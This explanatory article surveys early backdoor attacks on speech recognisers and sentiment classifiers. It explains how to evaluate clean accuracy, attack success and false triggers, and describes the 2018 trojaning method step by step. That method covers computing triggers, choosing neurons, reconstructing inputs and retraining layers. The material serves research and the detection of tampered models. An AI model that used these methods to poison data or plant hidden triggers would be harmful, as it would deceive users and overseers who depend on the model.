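# Backdoor attacks on speech recognition and sentiment classifiers: the early studies and how to judge them

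## What a backdoor is, and how speech and sentiment classifiers work

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs the model works as its user expects. Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in deep neural networks in 2017, mostly in image classifiers. Over the next few years they also demonstrated them in programs that recognise spoken words and in sentiment classifiers, which label a sentence or a review as positive or negative.

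Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, altered a word recogniser so that it still recognises ordinary recordings but outputs "seven" when they mix a short noise into a recording of someone saying "five". They report that people can hardly tell the recording with the noise from the original.

For text, *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (Dai and Chen, 2019) uses a film review that begins "I would love to have that two hours of my life back". A working sentiment classifier should label it negative. The attack aims to produce a classifier that does this, but labels the review positive if the sentence "I watched this 3D movie last weekend" appears anywhere in it. The added sentence contains no praise. It changes the label only because the classifier was trained on negative reviews, including this one, that contained the sentence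 and that the attacker had relabelled as positive.

### Terms and measures

A stamped input is an ordinary input with the attacker's trigger added. The target class is the label the attacker wants every stamped input to receive, "seven" in the first example and "positive" in the second. The source class is the true label of the inputs the attacker wants misclassified, here "five" and "negative". A clean model is the same model without a backdoor and serves as the baseline. Some authors call a backdoor a "trojan".

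Two measures describe how well an attack works. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unstamped test inputs that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of stamped test inputs that it assigns to the target class. The attacker needs both to be high. Clean accuracy matters because the customer may test the model before using it. In *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the customer does not fully trust the supplier, so they measure the delivered model's accuracy on labelled data they have held back and reject the model if its accuracy falls below a threshold.

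Attack success rate is easy to inflate by accidentally including inputs that already belong to the target class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) computes it on inputs with the trigger from every class except the target class. Suppose a test set holds equal numbers of recordings of ten spoken words, and a researcher adds the trigger noise to all of them. A clean model that ignores the noise will still assign about a tenth of the recordings to the target class, because a tenth of them belong there. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the rate for a clean model would be about a half.

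Leaving out inputs from the target class does not fully correct the attack's success rate, because a clean model also makes mistakes. One of Dai and Chen's examples of stamped negative reviews calls the film a "B movie gem" and recommends renting it. A clean classifier might well label that review positive even without the trigger, and the error would be counted as a successful attack. An easy check is to run the same stamped inputs through the clean model and count how many it assigns to the target class.

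A false trigger is an ordinary input, or a fragment of the trigger, that activates the backdoor unintentionally. For example, a real reviewer might mention in a negative review that she watched a 3D movie last weekend. If half of the trigger sentence is enough to flip the label, the classifier will label her review positive.

### Two attacks that are easy to confuse with backdoors

An adversarial example is an input altered to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. In the best-known case, a change too small for a person to notice makes an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work on speech recognisers that passed commands to them through noise or through sounds too high to hear. A backdoor attacker changes the model beforehand and can then add the same trigger to any input, whereas an adversarial attacker searches for weaknesses in an unaltered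 model, usually starting again for each input.

Gu and colleagues also contrast backdoors with stickers that other researchers designed to make a network without a backdoor misread a stop sign. The pattern on such stickers has to suit the network's weaknesses, whereas an attacker using a backdoor can choose any pattern, including an inconspicuous one. But arbitrary patterns gave Liu, Ma and colleagues poor results, so they compute their trigger from the model.

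Finding a noise that makes a suspect model classify "five" as "seven" does not prove that somebody planted a backdoor, because odd noises also cause errors in models without one.

The other related attack is poisoning meant to degrade a model. The attacker corrupts the training data to make the model perform worse, for instance by feeding a spam filter examples that make it block legitimate mail. A careful user can notice this attack because it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. A backdoor attacker may also use bad training examples, but wants to keep that accuracy unchanged.

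### The speech and sentence models

In most of the early studies, "speech recognition" meant choosing one word from a short list. The recogniser that Liu, Ma and colleagues attacked takes a short recording and picks one of ten English words, "zero" to "nine". It does not transcribe speech, and it has no surrounding sentence to check an unlikely word against. Results on such a model may not carry over to dictation software or voice assistants.

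The input to this recogniser is a spectrogram, a picture of a sound that shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. A convolutional network processes this picture much as it would a photograph. The network is made of layers of neurons. Each neuron's value, called its activation, is a weighted sum of values from the previous layer, plus a constant, passed through a fixed non-linear function. In a convolutional layer, each neuron depends only on a small patch of the previous layer, and neurons across the picture share one set of weights, called a filter, so the filter responds to the same local shape wherever it occurs. The last layer produces one number for each of the ten words, a standard function turns these numbers into probabilities, and the recogniser outputs the word with the highest probability. Liu and colleagues' network has 19 layers and about five million neurons.

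The recogniser works on pictures, so ideas from image backdoors transfer to it with little change. A burst of noise fills a patch of the spectrogram the way a sticker fills a patch of a photograph.

Text needs one more step because a network computes with numbers. A text model represents each word by a list of numbers, called a word embedding, and words with similar uses usually get similar lists. A review of M words with N numbers per word becomes a table of M rows and N columns. Both sentiment studies started from embeddings that others had trained. The code that Liu and Ma released for the trojaning study loads a public set named word2vec, and Dai and Chen use embeddings of 100 numbers per word.

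The two studies process the embeddings differently. The sentence classifier in the trojaning study is a small convolutional network with three layers, about 19,500 neurons and an input of 64 words. Its filters slide along the text and respond to a few neighbouring words at a time, so it detects short, telling phrases well but captures little of how the parts of a long passage relate.

Dai and Chen attack an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a text word by word and carries a memory along. At every word it updates the memory by a fixed rule:

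new memory = (forget gate × old memory) + (input gate × candidate)

The candidate is a set of values computed from the current word and the network's previous output. The gates are sets of numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the same two inputs. The forget gate sets how much of the old memory to keep, another gate sets how much of the candidate to add, and a third sets how much of the memory appears in the output. Dai and Chen's version processes the review in both directions, with a layer of 128 hidden units, and passes the final state to an ordinary layer that classifies the review as positive or negative. If the forget gate stays close to 1, information from an early sentence can remain in memory until the end of a long review. In principle, a trigger sentence can therefore affect the label from anywhere in the text, so an attacker can put it where it reads naturally.

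### Two routes of attack

An attacker has to fit the trigger detector into the model's existing architecture by changing only the weights, because the user normally specifies the architecture (how many layers, of what size) and would notice an extra network. A backdoor would be simple to build if the attacker could redesign the model. Gu and colleagues describe a design in which one network does the intended task, a second looks for the trigger, and a final layer overrides the first network's answer when the second finds it. With a fixed architecture, the attacker can get the necessary weights in two main ways.

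One way to plant a backdoor is to alter a finished model. The attacker downloads a trained model, changes its weights and passes on the altered copy. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker has full access to the model but no access to its training or test data, and they retrain part of the network on inputs reconstructed from the model. The attacker needs no part in the original training, but must persuade people to use the altered copy and must preserve its ordinary behaviour without the original data. Clean accuracy is therefore the main measure to check for this kind of attack.

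The other is data poisoning, which plants the backdoor by adding or altering training examples. In Dai and Chen's version, the attacker chooses a trigger sentence and a target class, inserts the sentence into some reviews from the source class, changes their labels to the target class and adds them to the training set. The user then trains the model as usual. Because training reduces the total error over all examples, the model learns the real task from the ordinary examples and the link between trigger and target class from the poisoned ones. The attacker needs a way to change the training data and, in this version, control over the labels, but does not need to know the model's design or training algorithm and never alters the finished model. Guo and colleagues put attacks in which the attacker cannot set the labels in a separate class, which they call clean-label attacks.

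The usual measure of an attacker's effort is the poisoning rate, which is the number of poisoned examples divided by the total number of training examples. Dai and Chen instead divide by the size of the original training set. The difference is negligible at low rates. For example, adding 100 poisoned reviews to an original 10,000 gives a rate of 1% by their formula and 0.99% by the usual one.

A dishonest trainer can combine the two routes. In *BadNets*, the attacker is the company that trains the model for a customer, and it may poison the data, change training settings such as the learning rate, or write the weights by hand. Guo and colleagues call this "full control", and use "partial control" for cases where the attacker influences only some of the training. A customer who receives a finished model from a dishonest trainer can examine only the model and its inputs and outputs, while someone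 who trains on data from a doubtful source can at least search the data.

On either route, the attacker must still get the trigger into an input once the model is in use. This takes no skill with film reviews, because anyone can post one. The difficulty is less clear for speech, because mixing a noise into a sound file differs from playing it in a room with a microphone.

### Where the idea came from

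Geigel (2013) built what he described as a neural network trojan several years before the studies of image classifiers. He trained a network on a compromised data set, with modified code around it, and encoded a malicious program in the weights alongside the data for the network's proper task. A specific input then caused the system to interpret the stored data as a program. Liu, Ma and colleagues give the example of a command that deletes the files on a Unix machine. Like the later backdoors, this attack has a hidden trigger, but the harm comes from running the malicious program, not from a wrong label.

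Guo and colleagues trace backdoors that cause misclassification back to 2017. In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues first planted one in a recogniser of handwritten digits, using a small mark in the corner of the image as the trigger. They then turned to traffic signs, where a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign made the network classify the sign as a speed limit. The backdoor lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point. Dai and Chen describe another study from that year, by Chen and colleagues, in which the trigger was a particular pair of glasses and a face recogniser identified anyone who wore them as the target person.

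In *Neural Trojans*, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), at the University of Maryland, backdoored a network that classified handwritten digits. The trigger was any image of a "4" in a printed computer font, with no stamp added. They mixed 864 such images into 60,000 ordinary training images, a poisoning rate of about 1.4%. Across ten backdoored networks, one for each possible target class, 99.2% of printed fours received the attacker's label. Clean accuracy averaged 97.77%, against 97.97% for the clean network. The gap is tiny, but the baseline is a single clean network, so we can't tell how much accuracy varies between clean training runs.

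The trojaning study dates from the same period. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2017) first issued it as a Purdue University technical report, and the conference version followed in February 2018.

The cost of training was part of the reason for this sudden interest. A large network could take weeks to train on many processors, and few people had the hardware, so many rented it. Gu and colleagues note that two days before the 2017 deadline of a leading machine-learning conference, the hourly price of one Amazon machine with 16 graphics processors reached its maximum of $144. Others saved money by downloading a trained model and fine-tuning it, which means training it further, usually on a smaller data set of their own. Either way, a stranger had produced the weights. In the 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues found weaknesses in two popular sources of such models, the Caffe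 Model Zoo and the Keras library, that would let an attacker swap in a backdoored model during the download.

The user had few ways to detect a backdoor. A person can learn almost nothing about what a network will do by reading its weights, and a buyer who could not afford to train the model had no clean copy to compare it with. The buyer could still test the model on ordinary data, but a competent attacker would have made sure it passed.

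## How to test a claim that a backdoor leaves clean accuracy intact

Suppose a study reports that its backdoored sentiment classifier labels 79% of ordinary reviews correctly and gives the attacker's label to 90% of reviews stamped with the trigger. These figures are hard to interpret alone, because the classifier might have reached 85% without the backdoor, and some of the stamped reviews might have received the attacker's label anyway. The six steps below add the missing comparisons.

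In the running example, an attacker wants a classifier to label negative reviews as positive, and a tester has 1,000 labelled test reviews, 500 negative and 500 positive. The example is invented, as are all numbers not attributed to a named study.

### Step 1: obtain a clean model

The clean model should differ from the backdoored one only in the attack. If the attacker poisoned the training data, the tester trains the same architecture with the same settings on the same data minus the poisoned examples. If the attacker altered a finished model, the original version serves as the clean model. Without this baseline, the tester has to compare against the published accuracy of a similar model, and any gap could come from different training data, settings or test items.

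Even the original model can be too weak a baseline if the attacker trained it further while planting the backdoor. Suppose the original labels 80% of reviews correctly, and further training on ordinary reviews alone would raise that to 83%. If the attacker's version also scores 80%, the backdoor seems not to have reduced accuracy, although the model would have scored three points higher without it. The tester can check for this by giving the original the same further training without the trigger and using the result as the baseline.

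### Step 2: compare clean accuracy on the same items

The tester runs the clean and backdoored models on the same reviews, none of which contain the trigger or appeared in either model's training data. If each model had its own test set, one set might be easier than the other. If the clean model labels 800 of 1,000 reviews correctly and the backdoored model labels 790 correctly, accuracy has dropped by one percentage point.

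A drop that small could be chance, because another 1,000 reviews would have given slightly different accuracies. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for the standard error, which estimates how far a measured accuracy typically lies from the accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar items:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the measured accuracy and n is the number of items. With p = 0.8 and n = 1,000, the standard error is about 1.3 points, and the 95% confidence interval, which is 1.96 standard errors on each side, runs from about 77.5% to 82.5%. The difference between the two accuracies is more uncertain because both are measured with error. If the tester treats the two accuracies as independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or about 1.8 points. The 95% confidence interval for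 the difference then runs from a drop of 4.5 points to a gain of 2.5.

Comparing the models item by item usually narrows this range. Both models are tested on the same reviews, so a batch of unusually hard ones lowers both accuracies and largely cancels out of the difference. The tester sets aside the reviews that both models got right or both got wrong, and counts how many of the rest each model got right. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, name McNemar's test as the standard method for checking whether these disagreements favour one model more than chance would explain.

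Suppose the models disagree on 14 reviews, and the clean model is right on 12 of them. If the models were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time, so the ten-review drop is probably real. If they instead disagree on 110 reviews, split 60 to 50, the drop is still ten reviews, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 39% of the time. Disagreements are likely to be few when the attacker has lightly altered a finished model, because the altered model still gives most of the same answers. Two separately trained models will probably disagree more, and even a review-by-review comparison may then be unable to distinguish a one-point drop from chance.

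Finding no significant drop in accuracy does not show that there is none. With 50 test reviews, almost any backdoor would pass. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which measures how further training changes a language model's behaviour, Kaplan (2026) states how large a change could still be present when his test detects none. In the case with 110 disagreements, the 95% interval runs from a gain of about one point to a drop of about three. The study could fairly claim that the backdoor lowers accuracy by at most about three points, but not that it has no effect. Small test sets are a common problem. Card and colleagues estimate that one widely used sentiment test set, with 1,821 sentences, can reliably detect only differences of about a point or more between strong models.

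These calculations also assume that the items are independent. A thousand recordings of spoken digits by 20 people are not independent, because a model that struggles with one person's accent will probably get many of that person's recordings wrong. Miller recommends a standard error that accounts for such groups. On one reading-comprehension test, accounting for them roughly tripled the standard error.

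If the drop in clean accuracy is real, the tester should also calculate the relative increase in errors. A fall from 99% to 96% raises the error rate from 1% to 4%, so users meet four times as many errors. A fall from 80% to 77% is also three points, but it increases errors by only 15%.

Overall accuracy doesn't show which classes the new errors fall in. If a recogniser is tested on 100 recordings of each of ten digits, a fall from 99% to 96% means 30 more errors. If the clean model misheard one "five" and all 30 new errors are also on "five", accuracy on that word drops from 99% to 69%. The tester should therefore compare accuracy class by class and check the source class most carefully, since the attack trains the model to relabel inputs from that class.

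### Step 3: stamp only source-class items

The tester now adds the trigger to the 500 negative test reviews and counts how many the backdoored model labels positive. The tester leaves out the positive reviews because including them would give even a trigger that does nothing a score of about 50%.

Including reviews that were already positive also overstates the success rate of triggers that do work. Suppose a test set has 500 negative and 500 positive reviews. The trigger flips 80% of the negative reviews, and the model labels every positive review containing the trigger correctly. The success rate over all 1,000 reviews is 90%, which implies a 10% failure rate, although the attack fails on 20% of the negative reviews.

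With more than two classes, the tester has to stamp items that match the claim. If the claim is that the trigger turns "five" into "seven", the tester stamps recordings of "five". If it is that the trigger turns any digit into "seven", the tester stamps recordings of the other nine digits and reports the success rate for each, because an average of 90% could mean that the trigger works 95% of the time on eight digits and 50% of the time on the ninth.

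The test reviews containing the trigger must also be new to the model. If the tester reuses poisoned training examples, the attack's success rate may be high only because the model has memorised them.

### Step 4: stamp the same items for the clean model

Next, the tester runs the clean model on the same stamped reviews. Together with the unstamped results from step 2, this gives four figures for the 500 negative reviews:

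| Share labelled positive | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 13% | 15% |
| Backdoored model | 14% | 90% |

The clean model mislabels 13% of the negative reviews without the trigger sentence. Adding the trigger sentence raises this to 15%, perhaps because some of its words are common in positive reviews.

Running the clean model matters most when the attacker rewrites the whole text instead of inserting a fixed phrase. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) examined attacks whose trigger is a writing style, such as that of poetry or the Bible. Clean models gave the attacker's label to between 79% and 91% of the rewritten texts, compared with less than 10% of texts with an ordinary inserted trigger. Shen and colleagues give two reasons. Some rewritten texts were so unlike the training data that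 any model might misclassify them. In others, the rewriting had changed the meaning, so the attacker's label was now correct.

They propose reporting the difference between the two models' success rates, which is 75 points in the example. This is simple, but it puts a ceiling on the score. An attack that worked on every review would get only 85 points, because the clean model already mislabels 15%. A corrected rate removes the ceiling:

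corrected rate = (s − b) / (1 − b)

Here s is the success rate on the backdoored model and b is the rate on the clean model. The formula assumes that a share b of the stamped reviews would receive the target label without the backdoor, so the backdoor can change only the remaining share, 1 − b. If it flips a fraction c of those, the total is s = b + (1 − b)c, and solving for c gives the formula. With s = 90% and b = 15%, the corrected rate is 75/85, or about 88%.

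Biologists call this Abbott's formula. Abbott, an entomologist, published it in 1925 to separate the insects killed by an insecticide from those that would have died anyway. *Biocontrol of invasive pheretimoid earthworms using Beauveria bassiana* applies it to earthworm deaths.

The correction depends on the assumption that the backdoored model would make the same mistakes as the clean model. When b is large, small changes in s also have a large effect on the corrected rate. With b = 80%, a success rate of 94% gives a corrected rate of 70%, but 92% gives 60%. A study should therefore publish s and b alongside the corrected rate.

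### Step 5: repeat the whole comparison over several runs

Training involves chance because the starting weights are usually random, the order of the examples varies, and in a poisoning attack so does the choice of examples to poison. McNemar's test can show that one backdoored model is worse than one clean model, but two clean models from different runs may also differ. Kaplan's method includes a null test for this kind of problem, which compares two samples from an unchanged model to see how much they differ. For a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input, the nearest equivalent is to train several clean models and compare them.

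Suppose five clean runs reach 80.4%, 79.1%, 80.9%, 79.6% and 80.0%, and five backdoored runs reach 79.3%, 80.2%, 78.6%, 79.9% and 79.5%. The averages are 80.0% and 79.5%. A researcher who ran each model once could have found anything from a gain of 1.1 points to a drop of 2.3. With all ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the average effect on this test set runs from a drop of about 1.5 points to a gain of about half a point. So even five runs of each are too few here to tell whether the backdoor slightly lowers clean accuracy.

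Attack success should also be measured over several runs. Rates of 98%, 97%, 96%, 99% and 60% average 90%, but the 60% run matters to an attacker who gets only one attempt. The study should report the rate for each run, or at least the range. If the attack starts from a finished model, the tester should repeat the alteration, ideally on several clean models, because any one of them may happen to be easy to alter.

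### Step 6: look for false triggers

A false-trigger test uses items from outside the target class that contain part of the trigger, or something resembling it, but not the trigger itself. It measures how often a model assigns these items to the target class. The tester runs the same items through the clean model for comparison.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) found in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* that some fragments of a long trigger sentence activated their backdoor nearly as often as the whole sentence did. They measure this with a false triggered rate, the attack success rate when a fragment replaces the trigger. A trigger's overall rate is the average over several fragments that people might plausibly write.

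Yang and colleagues insert each fragment into every test item outside the target class, rather than relying on items that already contain it. A test set may hold very few such items, even when the phrase is common in daily life. Different fragments would also occur in different items, which would make their rates hard to compare.

In the running example, the results might look like this:

| Inserted into the 500 negative reviews | Clean model | Backdoored model |
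|---|---|---|
| Whole trigger sentence | 15% | 90% |
| First half of the trigger | 14% | 62% |
| Second half of the trigger | 14% | 20% |
| Unrelated sentence of the same length | 15% | 16% |

The model responds mainly to the first half of the sentence. The tester should list the fragments separately, because averaging the two halves gives a false triggered rate of 41%, which hides this difference. The unrelated sentence tests whether the model reacts to these particular words. If it had also flipped most of the labels, the classifier would fail whenever someone inserted a sentence. For speech, the tester could use a quieter or shorter version of the trigger noise, and everyday noises of the same length.

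The problem in this table would barely change clean accuracy. Suppose one negative review in 200 contains the first half of the trigger. The test set would then have two or three such reviews, and the backdoor would flip the labels of one or two. A service that processes a million negative reviews would mislabel about 3,100 of the 5,000 that contain the phrase, and some of the reviewers might complain.

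False activations may be rare, so the tester should also count them on a large number of ordinary inputs. If a tester tries 1,000 ordinary inputs and sees no false activations, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), a study of backdoors in language models that use external tools, tests 5,000 ordinary requests and 1,000 that contain the trigger.

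### What a user can check with only a downloaded model

Most users can't carry out all six steps. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) describes a practitioner who downloads a model from a public collection and wants to check it for a backdoor before adopting it. Suppose the practitioner has the model, a public test set and the supplier's claim that the model is 80% accurate.

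The user can measure the model's accuracy overall and for each class, and calculate the standard error. If the model scores 70% on 1,000 items when 80% was expected, chance can't explain the gap. That is a good reason to reject the model, though the cause may be a faulty download or a mistake in preparing the inputs rather than a backdoor.

A score of 80% is much less informative. The supplier may have measured the advertised figure on the backdoored model, and without a clean model for comparison, the user can't tell whether the accuracy should have been 83%. The attacker can also download the public test set and train on it, so the model scores higher on it than on new reviews. Private test data prevents this, but a well-made backdoor can pass a private test too. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the accuracy of backdoored image classifiers on ordinary images stays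 close to the clean baseline.

The user can't measure the attack success rate, because that requires the trigger. Guessing the trigger is hopeless if it could be any sentence. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word sequences, and trying them all at a million guesses a second would take about three million years. A fragment of the trigger might activate the backdoor and shorten the search, but a few thousand failed guesses are very weak evidence that the model is clean. A user who has the weights, which Guo and colleagues call white-box access, can also examine the activations inside the network. This isn't possible with black-box access, where the user can only send inputs and read the outputs.

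If the supplier has published the training data and settings, a user with enough computing power can train a second model and compare the two models' outputs item by item. This may expose a supplier who altered the weights after training. The comparison won't help if the published data contains the poisoned examples, because the second model will probably learn the same backdoor.

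## Altering a finished model without its training data: the 2018 trojaning method

Without the training data, it is hard for an attacker to add a backdoor to a finished model and preserve its behavior on inputs that lack the trigger. If the attacker retrains the model only on inputs that contain the trigger and carry the target label, the model can fit them all by giving every input that label. Correctly labeled ordinary examples would prevent this, but the attacker doesn't have any.

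Liu and colleagues alter the model without its training data in three stages. They compute a trigger that strongly activates a neuron inside the network, reconstruct substitute training inputs from the network, and retrain the later layers on these inputs with and without the trigger.

They justify most of the design with experiments on VGG-Face, a 38-layer network that matches a photograph to one of 2,622 people. The trigger is a small patch on the photograph, and the backdoor should make the network identify anyone in a patched photograph as one chosen person, such as the actor A. J. Buckley. The tests use "original" photographs of people the network learned to recognise and "external" photographs of strangers from a public collection. The clean model identifies 78.0% of the original photographs correctly.

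### Computing the trigger

The attacker first chooses where the trigger will go and what shape it will have. A mask records this choice. It is a table of ones and zeros, the same size as the input, with ones inside the trigger region. The attacker then picks a neuron in an internal layer and searches for pixel values in that region that bring the neuron close to a high target value. The search minimises a squared error:

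cost = (target value − neuron's value)²

If the attacker uses several neurons, the cost is the sum of their squared errors.

The search method is gradient descent. In ordinary training, gradient descent adjusts the weights while the inputs stay fixed. Here the weights stay fixed and the input changes. In each round, the attacker calculates how the cost would respond to a small change in each input value (the gradient), multiplies the result by the mask, and updates the input:

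new input = old input − step × mask × gradient

The trigger region starts with random values. Everything outside it starts at zero and stays there, because the mask multiplies those parts of the gradient by zero. The search ends when the loss is low enough or after a fixed number of rounds.

For example, suppose a neuron has two inputs with weights 2 and −1. Both inputs start at 0.1, the target value is 10 and the step size is 0.05. The neuron's value is 2 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, which leaves a gap of 9.9. The gradient for each input is −2 × gap × weight, or −39.6 for the first input and 19.8 for the second. The update therefore raises the first input by 1.98 and lowers the second by 0.99.

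| Round | First input | Second input | Neuron's value | Gap to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 9.90 |
| 1 | 2.08 | −0.89 | 5.05 | 4.95 |
| 2 | 3.07 | −1.39 | 7.53 | 2.48 |
| 3 | 3.57 | −1.63 | 8.76 | 1.24 |

Each update closes a fraction of the gap equal to 2 × step × (2² + 1²), which is 0.5 here, so the gap halves every round. A step of 0.1 would reach the target at once, and any step above 0.2 would overshoot by more each time. Changing a third input with a weight of 3 would help more than changing either of the others, but if that input were outside the trigger region, the mask would hold it at zero.

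In a real network, several layers separate the pixels from the chosen neuron, so the gradient changes as the pixels change and the search may stall before it reaches the target. In one illustration by Liu and colleagues, the attacker aims for 100 but raises the neuron's value from 0.1 to only 10, which they consider large enough.

### Choosing the neuron

Some neurons barely responded, even after a very large number of rounds. Liu and colleagues noticed that these neurons had weak connections to the neighbouring layers, so they choose the neuron with the strongest connections. For each neuron t in the chosen layer, they add up the absolute values of the weights on its incoming connections and take the neuron with the largest sum:

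chosen neuron = the t that maximises Σⱼ |W(j, t)|

W(j, t) is the weight from neuron j in the preceding layer to neuron t. Taking absolute values makes sense because a strong negative weight is as useful to the attacker as a strong positive one. If the weight is negative, the attacker lowers neuron j's output instead of raising it.

The neuron in the example scores 3. A neuron with weights 0.2 and −0.1 would score 0.3, and with the same step its gap would shrink by only 0.5% per round. Its inputs would also have to be about ten times as large to reach the target, but pixel brightness has an upper limit.

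The rule uses one layer of connections and ignores the mask, so it doesn't show whether a neuron's strong connections lead back to the trigger region. Liu and colleagues concede that one layer may not reflect how well connected a neuron is overall, but they found that using one layer worked well enough in practice.

The evidence for the rule is a comparison between neuron 81, which the rule selected, and neuron 11, which was picked at random. The search raised neuron 81 from 0 to 107, and the backdoor worked on 91.6% of stamped original photographs, with a clean accuracy of 71.7%. Neuron 11 stayed at 0, the backdoor worked on only 47.4% of stamped photographs, and clean accuracy fell to 57.3%. This shows that a bad choice of neuron can greatly weaken the attack, but one random neuron that never responded is weak evidence of how well a typical one would do.

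Using more neurons made the face backdoor worse. It worked on 86.8% of stamped original photographs with one neuron, 81.3% with two, and 53.4% with all the neurons in the layer. Clean accuracy was about the same with one or two neurons but fell by almost ten points with all of them. Liu and colleagues attributed this to the neurons that are hard to excite.

The choice of layer also matters, and the best results came from layers in the middle of the network. A convolutional neuron close to the input depends on only a small patch of the picture, so most of the trigger has no effect on it. If the neuron is close to the output, the attacker has few layers left to retrain.

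### Reconstructing training inputs

The attacker now needs ordinary examples for all 2,622 people and gets them from the network by a similar search. For each label, the attacker starts from some picture and changes it until the network assigns it that label with a probability close to 1. The search again minimizes a squared error, (1 − the label's probability)², but it uses no mask, so the whole picture can change.

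For faces, Liu and colleagues start from the average of many photographs in an unrelated public collection, which makes the search shorter than starting from a random image. The network might at first give the chosen person a probability of 0.1. The finished picture usually looks nothing like that person, but the network gives them a very high probability.

Pictures made this way contain many sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels, and the retrained network might learn to rely on them. Liu and colleagues therefore smooth the picture in each round. They look for a picture y that stays close to the unsmoothed picture x but varies less from pixel to pixel, by minimising

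½ Σ (x − y)² + λ × V(y)

where V(y) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and λ sets how much smoothness counts. Suppose a picture has just two pixels, with values 0 and 10, and λ is 2. The best compromise is 2 and 8. Making both pixels 5 would remove the difference entirely, but would change the picture too much.

In the paper's example, smoothing raised clean accuracy from 69.7% to 71.4%, while attack success stayed about the same, going from 98.9% to 98.5%. The paper gives the gain in clean accuracy as 2.7 points, but these figures differ by only 1.7.

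Liu and colleagues state that training on the reconstructed pictures gives about the same accuracy as training on the original data. The network starts with its original weights and already recognises the right people, so the reconstructed pictures only have to stop it from losing that ability while it learns the trigger. The result would be surprising for a network trained from scratch, because the pictures don't look like anyone.

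Generating the training inputs takes most of the attacker's time. For the face model, on a laptop, it took 5,000 minutes, compared with 12.7 minutes to generate the trigger and 218 minutes to retrain the model, for a total of about three and a half days. The paper claims that the attack can alter a very complex model within a single day, but Liu and colleagues' conference slides give "several days", which fits the time measured for the face model. The word recogniser took about seven hours and the sentence classifier less than two.

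Those times also suggest that the attackers made more than one input per label for the smaller models. The word recogniser took 40 minutes for each of its ten labels, while the much larger face model took about two minutes per label. The paper describes only one reconstructed input per label and does not explain the difference.

Later researchers found other ways to preserve a model's behaviour without its training data. In *A Practical Trigger-Free Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) train the altered model to reproduce the original model's outputs, a technique called knowledge distillation, and limit how much they change the weights that matter most for its existing abilities. They note that most backdoor attacks still assume access to the original training data.

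### Retraining the later layers

Each reconstructed picture goes into the new training set twice, once without the trigger and with its own label, and once with the trigger and the target label. If the labels are A, B, C and D and the target is D, the copies without the trigger keep their own labels, and every copy with the trigger is labeled D.

The attacker then retrains only the layers after the chosen neuron, starting from the original weights. This takes much less computation than retraining the whole network. The weights between the input and the neuron also stay the same, so the trigger still activates the neuron just as strongly.

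Retraining strengthens the connection from the neuron to the target label. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the neuron has a value of 0.1 without the trigger and 10 with it. Retraining doubles the connection's weight from 0.5 to 1, which raises the neuron's contribution to the target's score from 5 to 10 on a stamped photograph, but only from 0.05 to 0.1 on an ordinary one. Retraining also reduces other weights leading to the target label, so that the model does not start assigning that label to ordinary photographs.

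The same arithmetic shows why the attacker wants a computed trigger. Suppose an arbitrary sticker raises the neuron only from 0.1 to 0.2. The connection would need a weight of 50 to add 10 to the target's score when the sticker is present. The neuron would then also add 5 to that score on every ordinary photograph, and the network would start to misidentify other people as the target.

### The designs that failed

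Liu and colleagues tried several other designs on the face model. The table gives their results, with the working method in the last row.

| Design | Clean accuracy on original photographs | Attack success on stamped original photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on stamped public photographs | 73.5% | 36% |
| Predicting the weights, linear formula | 39% | 80% |
| Predicting the weights, quadratic formula | 1% | 1% |
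| Predicting the weights, exponential formula | 64% | 68% |
| Arbitrary trigger, with weights raised directly | 65% | 64% |
| Trigger computed from the output neuron | 78.0% | 18.7% |
| Trigger computed from an internal neuron | 78.0% | 100% |

In their first attempt, they skipped the reconstruction and added the trigger to public photographs of strangers. They trained the model further on those photographs, using a method that makes only small changes to the weights so that the model keeps its existing abilities. The backdoor then worked on 99% of the strangers but on only 36% of the people the model had originally been trained to recognize. Testing only on public photographs would therefore have made the attack look almost perfect. Liu and colleagues explain that the model's existing evidence for a familiar face outweighs the small changes. A stranger's face is easier to override because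 it produces no strong response in the network.

The regression design requires the attacker to have part of the training data. The attacker retrains the model on growing subsets of it, with and without the trigger, and records how the weights change. A formula fitted to these changes then predicts what the weights would be after retraining on the full data. Liu and colleagues tried three formulas, but none came close to producing a usable model, which they attribute to the complicated relationship between weights and training data. For the linear formula, their table lists 39% clean accuracy and 80% attack success, while their text swaps the two figures. The table is more plausible, since 80% clean accuracy would be better than the clean model's.

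They also tried to let the attacker choose any trigger, such as a company logo, again with part of the training data. They looked for neurons whose values changed a lot when they added the logo to a photograph, and then increased the weights from those neurons to the labels. This didn't work because the logo affected many neurons slightly and none strongly.

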